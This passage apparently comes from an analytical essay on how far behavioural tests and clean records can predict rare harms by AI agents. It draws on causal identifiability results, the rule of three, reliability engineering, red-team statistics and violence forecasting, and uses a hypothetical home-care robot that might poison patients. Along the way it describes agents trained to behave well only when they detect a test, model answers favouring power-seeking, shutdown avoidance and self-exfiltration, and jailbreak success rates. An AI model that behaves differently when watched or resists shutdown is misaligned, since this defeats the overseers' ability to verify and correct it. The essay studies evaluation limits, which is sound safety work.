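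A milder version of the problem appears in tests of language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B found its way across small grids to a goal square. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door on the way, and it always reached the goal. Other grids had a key but no door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

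The model may have learned to value keys, or it may have wrongly expected to need one. The counts fit both explanations, but the two would lead to different behaviour in a grid where the model is certain that all the doors are open. Arghal and colleagues note that well-designed experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it perfectly and carries it unchanged into every new environment, and if everything relevant is visible. They doubt that these conditions hold for agents built on language models.

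### Two beliefs that fit the same record

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer when the goal is known and only the beliefs are hidden. They assume the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility lies between 0 and 1. The observer sees how often each outcome follows each decision, but can't see the model.

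The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there match the real effects. In symbols, P̂_*d*(*V*) = P_*d*(*V*) for every decision *d*, where *V* is the set of observed variables, P gives the real probabilities and P̂ gives the agent's. Grounding is plausible for an agent with plenty of practice in that environment, but it doesn't determine what the agent believes about an environment that has changed.

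Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody can tell which kind a patient is. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives two internal models that the AI might have. Each entry shows first whether the patient would recover with A, then whether the patient would recover with B.

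| Kind of patient | Usual level | At the usual level | Fixed at 1, Model 1 | Fixed at 1, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models agree about every patient at the usual level, so no amount of data from ordinary practice could distinguish them. With the second drug, Model 1 gives treatments A and B expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the AI would choose B. Model 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.4, so it would choose A. The models still agree about patients of kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree only about the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes.

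### When an observer can rule a decision out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every internal model that fits the data. An agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability is enough for the engineer if the fatal decision is the one ruled out.

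Their main theorem says when this is possible. Suppose someone fixes part of the environment in a condition *z*, such as blood pressure at level 1, and the agent can see some context *c*, such as the patient's age. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, three shares of the earlier cases matter for each decision *d*:

- *k*(*d*), the share in which *c* and *z* both held
- *s*(*d*), the share in which *c* and *z* both held and the decision succeeded
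- *n*(*d*), the share in which *z* did not hold

The expected utility that the agent assigns to *d* in the new situation then lies between

*s*(*d*) / (*k*(*d*) + *n*(*d*)) and (*s*(*d*) + *n*(*d*)) / (*k*(*d*) + *n*(*d*)).

The lower limit is the value if all the cases without *z* would have become failures in context *c*, and the upper limit is the value if they would all have become successes. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its upper limit is below the lower limit of some other decision. When the limits overlap, there are always two internal models that fit all the data but rank the decisions differently.

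In the medical example the AI sees no context, so *k* + *n* = 1, which simplifies the arithmetic. Blood pressure was not at level 1 for 60 per cent of patients. With A, another 20 per cent were at level 1 and recovered, and with B, another 40 per cent did. The expected utility of A is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8, and that of B between 0.4 and 1. B's advantage over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data help a little, since without them either figure could have been −1.

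The outcome would be different if most patients had already been at level 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 per cent were, that 90 per cent of all patients were at level 1 and recovered with B, and that only 20 per cent were at level 1 and recovered with A. B's expected utility must then be between 0.90 and 0.95 and A's between 0.20 and 0.25, so the AI will certainly choose B.

By the same formula, if there is no context and the treatment doesn't affect how common *z* is, the observer can rule something out only if *z* already held in more than half of the earlier cases. The "new" situation must therefore have already been common for the observer to learn anything about the agent's preference in it. If it had never come up, the data wouldn't rule out any preference.

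### More environments and vaguer changes

An observer can predict an agent better with records from several environments. Bellot and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for an agent grounded in all of them, in which the observer may use whichever environment gives the tightest limit for each decision. Suppose the new patients take drugs that fix both their blood pressure and their heart rate. If only 40 per cent of ordinary patients had both at the fixed levels, 60 per cent of cases are uncertain. But if the AI has also practised on patients who took only the blood-pressure drug, and 90 per cent of them had a heart rate at the fixed level, only 10 per cent of cases are uncertain. So when an engineer can't test the robot under all of the new conditions together, it is still worth testing it under some of them.

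A vague description of the change has the opposite effect. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure will be different but not what, it might interpret the warning in any way, so the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. The agent's preference between two treatments could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Some information about the new environment narrows this range again. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the medical AI to older patients, 90 per cent of whom are at level 1 instead of 40 per cent. If the AI and the observer both know this figure, B's advantage over A can't be lower than about −0.55, although A's advantage over B could still be as low as −1.

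Bellot and colleagues also relax their other assumptions. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the one its designers measure, and that the two agree in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the designers' measure indicates health. The limits then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two notions are related, both limits fall to −1. An engineer who is unsure of the robot's goals is in this last position and can't use the theorem without some evidence about them.

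These limits describe the worst case, in which every internal model that fits the data counts as possible, however contrived, and none is assigned a probability. So although neither decision can be ruled out, one may still be far more likely than the other.

### What the agent believes about harm

An observer can also ask how much harm the agent thinks it is doing. Bellot and colleagues use the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. If an agent is treating a patient, for example, the expected harm of its chosen action is the probability that the patient dies from that action but would have survived some default action.

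The data don't show this directly, because no patient gets both. Let *a* be the probability that a patient would survive either way. The expected harm is then *p*₀ − *a*. The value of *a* can't be more than *p*₀ or *p*₁, and it can't be less than 0 or *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1. Putting these limits into *p*₀ − *a* gives

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) gives these limits for the probability that an outcome depends on an action in this way. If the agent is grounded, its own values of *p*₀ and *p*₁ match the observed ones, so the same limits apply to the harm it believes it is doing.

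Bellot and colleagues mistakenly print a different formula in both the preprint and the published version. It runs from max(0, *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1) to min(*p*₀, *p*₁), which are the limits on *a*, the probability of surviving either way. When both actions always save the patient, nobody is harmed, but this formula gives an expected harm of 1.

Suppose the medical AI gives ordinary patients treatment B when the default is A, and count recovery in place of survival. Then *p*₀ is 0.4 and *p*₁ is 0.6, so by the corrected formula the expected harm is between 0 and 0.4. In both models in the table it is 0.2, because patients of kind 3 recover only with A. An AI can therefore choose the treatment that is better on average while believing that it harms one patient in five. The upper limit is more reassuring when deaths are rare, because it is never more than 1 − *p*₁, the death rate under the chosen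 action. If one patient in 10,000 dies, the agent can't believe that it is killing more than one in 10,000. This limit holds only where the agent is grounded, and not in a new environment.

### Which hypotheses are allowed

A more general argument dispenses with internal models of cause and effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers hypotheses about how an agent behaves in every possible history, and a test that covers only finitely many histories. He makes three assumptions:

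1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in the histories that the test covers.
2. The agent's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
3. The set of possible hypotheses includes two that agree on all the tested histories and disagree on others.

No result of the test can distinguish those two hypotheses, because each tested history, and therefore every possible set of results, has the same probability under both.

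The argument depends on its third assumption, which is very close to the conclusion. If we allow both "the robot never poisons anybody" and "the robot never poisons anybody before 2031" as hypotheses, no test that finishes in 2030 can distinguish them. The same is true of "bread nourishes people" and "bread nourishes people before 2031", yet people still expect bread to nourish them. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is conditional on there being no inductive biases or constraints that fix how the agent behaves outside the test.

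His own illustration is more worrying than the date example because the exception has a natural cause. An agent has to cross a grid with lava on it, and in all 1,000 test layouts the bridge over the lava has blue guardrails. In real use the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava. Another has learned to follow guardrails and falls in when there are none. A third takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise risks a short cut. All three can pass every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave well when its instructions contained explicit signs of a test and differently when the signs were only implicit, so such agents can exist. (Agents that adapt to tests raise further problems of their own.)

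He does derive a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let *I* be the information that the agent's observations give it about which of the two it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2*I*), so an agent that can't tell them apart at all (*I* = 0) must behave the same way in both. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but a weak guarantee against rare acts. To be sure that the probability of a fatal dose rises by no more than one in 10,000, the engineer would need *I* to be no more than five billionths. An agent that always knows which situation it is in has an *I* of about 0.69. Anything that happens only in real use, such as a visitor's unusual request, also counts as a cue.

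### Why extrapolation often works

People who make predictions don't treat all the hypotheses that fit the evidence as equally likely, and they usually favour the simpler ones. "Gives the prescribed dose" is simpler than "gives the prescribed dose unless the patient's name has seven letters and it is raining", because the exception has to be spelled out. Suppose each extra binary digit needed to describe a rule halves the rule's starting probability. A rule with an exception that takes 20 digits to describe then starts about a million times less probable than the plain rule. Passing tests that don't trigger the exception won't change that ratio. There are many possible exceptions, so their combined probability may not be negligible, but few of them would affect any one situation.

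This is consistent with what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. A predictor can't use simplicity to choose among the four descriptions of the nurse, but it doesn't need to choose, because they all describe the same policy. It only has to favour simple policies over complicated ones. Doing so helps the engineer avoid predicting strange exceptions, but is much less help in avoiding a rule that is simple and wrong. "Obeys confident people" is about as simple as "obeys doctors", and "avoids lava" is no simpler than "follows guardrails".

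Shared origin is a second reason that past behaviour can help predict what an agent will do in a new situation. Most people have never seen their neighbour in a burning building, but they know how other people behave in fires, and the neighbour has the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing. The inference is even stronger for software. If two robots run the same code and have the same memories, the record of one may show how the other would act in a situation it has never faced. But copies also share their faults. If no robot of this model has ever met a confident visitor, we cannot tell from a million hours of service by its copies which rule they all follow.

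The best reason to expect a prediction to hold in a new situation is knowledge of the mechanism behind the behaviour. An engineer who knows that the robot checks an electronic signature before every dose can predict how it will respond to a confident visitor, even if no robot has ever met one. Bellot and colleagues show in their medical example that assumptions about causal structure narrow the limits on the AI's preferences. They also cite earlier proofs that an agent which can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its world. An agent that has coped with many different changes is therefore unlikely to have badly wrong beliefs about the next one of the same sort, though its goals may still be bad.

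Theory also helps predict what people will do. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that a language model predicted human choices in settings with no earlier data much better when it was given instructions that were drawn from theories of behaviour and checked in related settings.

### How well predictions do in practice

We can partly measure how far to trust these reasons. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, is enough to predict its choices. The models had to judge whether patients should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each of 500 cases in each subject, they asked the models for 16 different responses, some of them probabilities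 and others decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds.

One study estimated each model's belief about a case from some of its responses and used that estimate to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Less capable models were much less predictable.

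Smolin and Wilder then tried a harder test, closer to what an engineer needs. They fitted their method to two subjects and predicted decisions in a third, or fitted it to two ways of wording a decision and predicted responses to a third wording. For instance, they might tell the model to act if the probability was above one third, or tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A rational agent would make the same decisions under either instruction. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. More capable models were easier to predict because they applied their beliefs more consistently. But the researchers always had some of the model's other responses about the same case, and the model had no reason to mislead them. An engineer who asked the robot whether it would poison someone couldn't count on either advantage.

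Predicting particular people has gone less well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

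| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model was 75 per cent accurate, but it was almost as accurate when given no information about the person, because it had mostly learned how people in general answer. The correlations measure how well it told people apart. The highest, 0.197, means that the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people on a typical question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where models often had low average errors even though their predictions for each person were close to what they would have predicted for anyone.

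Other methods may do better. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that Centaur, a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did and also handled new tasks. But such success can come largely from knowing what most people do. Murder is so rare that a predictor that answers "no" for everybody is almost always right, even though it never identifies a murderer.

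## What a clean test record shows about rare harm

Because killing is so rare, even a dangerous agent can pass a long series of tests. Suppose the engineer gives the home-care robot 3,000 simulated requests for medicine, and it never gives a fatal dose. Suppose also that the robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, that the simulated requests are a fair sample of real ones, and that the outcome of one request doesn't affect the next. Even under these generous assumptions, a robot with this record could still cause a great many deaths.

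### The rule of three

If the robot gives a fatal dose with probability *p* per request, its chance of getting through *n* independent requests without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The engineer can work out how large *p* could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

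*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 1 per cent.

The robot's 3,000 clean trials can't rule out a fatal dose rate as high as 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 robots each give 50 doses a day, they will give a billion doses in about five and a half years, and at that rate a million of them would be fatal. The true rate could also be zero. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in a billion, the engineer would need 3 billion clean trials, and even then the robots could cause an average of one death per billion doses.

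If the true rate were higher than this limit, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. That does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is lower, because that probability also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test. The limit is also not a best estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "It is better to be candid than conservative". It warns that people who use such limits to be cautious may make worse decisions later, and recommends starting from all the information available.

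*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose the engineer looks for ten kinds of fatal error and finds none in 3,000 trials. Adding the ten limits of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 100. But the trials contained no fatal error of any kind, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for all ten together.

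### Equipment that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why this requirement is reasonable: a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

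In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

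Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. They applied this method to one program whose chance of failing on an input had dropped from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent after six bugs were removed. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

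Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in terms of future performance. If an observer starts with no idea how often a system fails and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of another 1,000 clean hours and only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. It needs a record of a billion clean hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

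An observer with good reason to expect high reliability can conclude more from a clean test record. That reason might come from the developer's record with earlier products. If all *n* of them met the required standard, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the probability that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this assumes that the new product is as likely to succeed as the old ones, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

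Testing is easier when a system makes few decisions and a computer can simulate them quickly. Flight software may handle ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 months. Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said that confidence then depends more on whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are trustworthy. If the robot's marking program has no record that two drugs are deadly together, it will pass that combination every time, whether there are 3,000 trials or 3 billion.

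They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Meanwhile, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

### Common harms and rare ones

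A clean record is much better evidence against harms that would be common if the agent were dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much better by comparing a harm rate with one half as high. After *n* clean prompts, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^*n*.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The probability of 520 clean responses is 0.594 if the rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 and 0.771 if it is 1 in 2,000, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds on the two rates would still give the higher one a 44 per cent chance. The table shows how this changes with the rates.

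| Rates compared | Chance of passing all 520 at the higher rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

In the first row, the same 520 clean prompts would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can show a lot about common harms but very little about rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean record can halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

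The evidence is weak partly because the two rates being compared are so close. But an agent that does harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of a clean record on 520 prompts, so the likelihood ratio would be only 0.59 even against a perfectly harmless agent.

The engineer can do better by improving the test. Suppose that a team of skilled testers, given a week to make the robot give a fatal dose, would succeed with 90 per cent of dangerous designs and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence about rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. (The 90 and 10 per cent are Kaur's illustrative figures, not measurements of any real team.)

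A high success rate against dangerous designs isn't enough to make the testers' failure strong evidence that a design is acceptable. If they would also break 85 per cent of acceptable designs, their failure has a likelihood ratio of only about two thirds, and five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. Kaur also warns against counting each attempt as a separate trial. The testers learn from one attempt what to try next, so the whole week is one trial.

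To find out whether the testers catch 90 per cent of dangerous designs, someone has to give them designs known to be dangerous. The engineer could train some copies of the robot to poison patients in unusual situations and see how many the testers catch. If real dangerous robots are harder to catch than these copies, the measured rate will be too high. Estimating how often the testers would break an acceptable design is even harder, because someone first has to know which designs are acceptable.

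### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only failures wastes information when an agent acts partly at random. A language model that has refused a dangerous request a hundred times may still have a small chance of answering it on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among the much larger number of queries in deployment.

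The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high, and extends the line to rarer queries. There is some theoretical reason to expect a straight line, because the extreme values of many distributions follow one.

As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from −8 to −4. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance of causing harm, and the worst in 100,000 will have a 10⁻¹ chance, or one in ten. A test that ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have shown no harm.

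In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their untuned base versions were to give a specific harmful answer to each request. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time. The forecast's average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

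Another test covered misaligned actions. A model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to work in sales or medicine. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own data elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

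The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold jump. They expect the line to continue that far but haven't shown that it does. The method also fails if none of the test queries comes close to causing harm. For example, a robot that poisons anyone who insults its maker might have practically no chance of giving a fatal dose in response to any other request, so a line fitted to those other requests would give no warning.

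### Reaching a rare event in stages

To estimate the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event to within about 10 per cent, an assessor needs some 10 million ordinary samples. Structural engineers have long reduced this number by dividing the event into stages. If one simulation in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through five stages, the event's probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At each stage, the engineers start new simulations from those that reached it. With 20,000 simulations per stage, they need only about 100,000 in all.

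The stages can be hard to choose. For the robot they might be increasingly excessive doses, but nobody knows what stages lead to a language model's misbehaviour. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of normal and failed behaviour to measure how close each new case is to failure. Its first test was on a program that reads handwritten digits, which misread slightly altered images about 4 times in 1,000. Its estimates of this rate were off by about 1 in 100,000 on average. A standard version of the staged method was off by nearly 6 in 1,000, which is more than the rate itself.

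They then estimated how often users would get Llama-3.1-8B to break its safety rules. Their estimates differed by 2.6 per cent on average from reference rates that were uncertain by about 28 per cent either way. These failures were rare mainly because the researchers assumed few users were attackers. The model failed 5 to 25 per cent of the time against an actual attacker, so the researchers had plenty of failures to learn from. When they switched to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42 per cent until they recalibrated the method with examples of that attack.

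This limits its use for predicting a first killing, when there are no earlier killings to learn from. The method's statistical guarantee makes it unlikely that the estimate is many times too high, but doesn't prevent it from being too low, which matters more for safety.

### Harm that takes several steps

To kill a patient, a robot might have to unlock the drug drawer, choose a lethal drug, alter the patient's record and give the dose. Testers can start it at the beginning of each step, as though it had completed the earlier ones, and see whether it succeeds. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that what testers can conclude from a clean record depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

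Suppose a task has *k* steps, each try at a step has a small probability *p* of success, and the agent gets *B* tries in total. If every failure sends it back to the first step, its chance of completing the task is about *Bp*^*k*. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!, as long as *Bp* is small. With four steps, *p* = 0.001 and 100 tries, the chance is about 1 in 10 billion if the agent has to start over after each failure and about 1 in 240,000 if it keeps its progress.

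They apply this to a 2024 evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. Suppose an assessor wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1 per cent. If failure erases all progress, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports it for only 10. Giving an agent a memory or a way to save its work can therefore invalidate an old safety claim, even if the agent is no better at any single step.

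These figures assume that the agent can't skip a step, and that its chance of succeeding at each step is never higher in real use than in the tests, even after it has got through the earlier steps. The second assumption fails if a single cause can make several steps easier at once. Suppose a faulty update disables every lock in a building one day in a hundred, and the locks work on all other days. If two locks are tested separately on random days, each opens 1 per cent of the time, which suggests a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting through both. The real chance is 1 in 100, because both locks fail on the same days.

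### Trials that resemble each other but not real use

Test prompts are rarely independent, because their writers often produce many versions of the same request. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the robot's 3,000 trials consist of 120 situations with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 880 independent trials. The rule of three then gives a limit of roughly 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000.

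Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which says that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of bad responses. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to a bad response, but not how often users would receive one.

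An unrepresentative mix of cases can also mislead. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs finds that it is 94 per cent accurate, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs gets 86 per cent. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7 per cent. Both testers could correct their results by weighting them to match those proportions, but only because they know the proportions and have tested enough of each animal.

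Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 1 per cent of the robot's requests come with a forged doctor's order. A fair sample of 3,000 requests then includes only about 30 forgeries. If the robot gives no fatal doses in the sample, it could still give one in response to about 1 in 10 forged orders. If the tests included no forgeries, they would set no limit on this rate unless we also assumed something about how the robot responds to forged orders.

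A clean record may also stop applying when the developer changes the agent. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what would happen if a new safeguard refused an agent's risky computer commands and let it try something else. A log of 7,200 earlier runs couldn't show this for either of two versions of the safeguard, because it contained no case of the agent reacting to a refusal. The researchers then restored saved states and reran only the runs that the safeguard would have interrupted. This led to the same decisions as live trials, with half as many calls to the agent.

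### When one death is too many

For many harms, knowing the average rate is enough. A company can tolerate one rude answer in every 10,000 and apologise for it. With killing, the aim may be that the agent never does it during its whole period of service, which is far harder to establish than a low average rate.

Suppose the robots will handle *N* requests altogether and the engineer wants the chance of any death to be at most 1 per cent. The probability of a fatal dose per request must then be no more than about 0.01/*N*. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 ÷ (0.01/*N*), or 300*N*, clean trials, which is 300 for every request the robots will ever handle. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, gives 99 per request. Neither number of trials is possible for a billion requests unless simulated trials are extremely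 cheap and completely trustworthy.

A single failure can also suggest that the average rate of harm is low. Kaur's 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and about three at 1 in 200, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. This reasoning is sensible for rude answers. But if the one failure was a deliberate poisoning, the engineer has learned that the robot will poison someone in circumstances like those of the test, and the 519 harmless responses don't change that. Kaur treats whether the robot would do such a thing at all as a separate question, on which a clean record is almost no evidence but one reproduced failure can be strong evidence.

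An average death rate also doesn't show how many people might die at once. One robot design might kill one patient per million requests, while another has a one-in-a-trillion chance per request of killing a million people. Both average one death per million requests. Ten million trials would almost certainly reveal that the first design kills patients, but the second would have a 99.999 per cent chance of passing them all.

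For harms this rare, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini say that if the evidence is still too weak, society can refuse to use the system or openly accept a higher risk. They regard this choice as political and think engineers shouldn't disguise it by claiming more than their tests can prove.

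## How well violence by human beings can be predicted

As early as the 1920s, American researchers forecast how prisoners would behave on parole by adding up points for each risk factor. Psychiatrists, judges and juries have made many more forecasts of violence since then, and researchers have checked some of them against what people went on to do. These forecasters had advantages over the engineer who has to judge the home-care robot. They were judging other humans, often with long personal records and published crime rates. They still found violence very hard to predict, largely because serious violence is rare.

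### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 people in a million will kill someone within a year, and that a test flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. In a population of a million, the test flags 9 of the 10 future killers and about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people. Of the roughly 10,009 people flagged, 9 will kill someone within the year.

A test's positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to do what it predicts. Here it is 9 in 10,009, or about 1 in 1,100. A flagged person is still about 90 times as likely to kill as someone picked at random. But for half the flagged people to be future killers, the test would have to flag only about 9 harmless people in a million, instead of 10,000.

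The same test would do much better in a group where killing is more common. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) used records in which about 1 in 100 people under supervision in Philadelphia were charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. In that group, about half of the imaginary test's alarms would be correct. Forecasters therefore usually study people who have already broken the law or been violent, and we can learn little from their results about killers with no record. Real forecasts are also far less accurate than this imaginary test.

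### Expert judgement and the Baxstrom patients

A clinical prediction is an expert's opinion after studying a case. An actuarial prediction comes from a fixed rule that combines facts such as age and past convictions, based on how people with similar characteristics behaved in the past. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two methods in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and concluded that the rules generally did at least as well as the experts. One advantage of a rule is that it gives the same facts the same weight every time. Berk and colleagues report that criminologists widely agree that clinical forecasts are much less reliable than actuarial ones.

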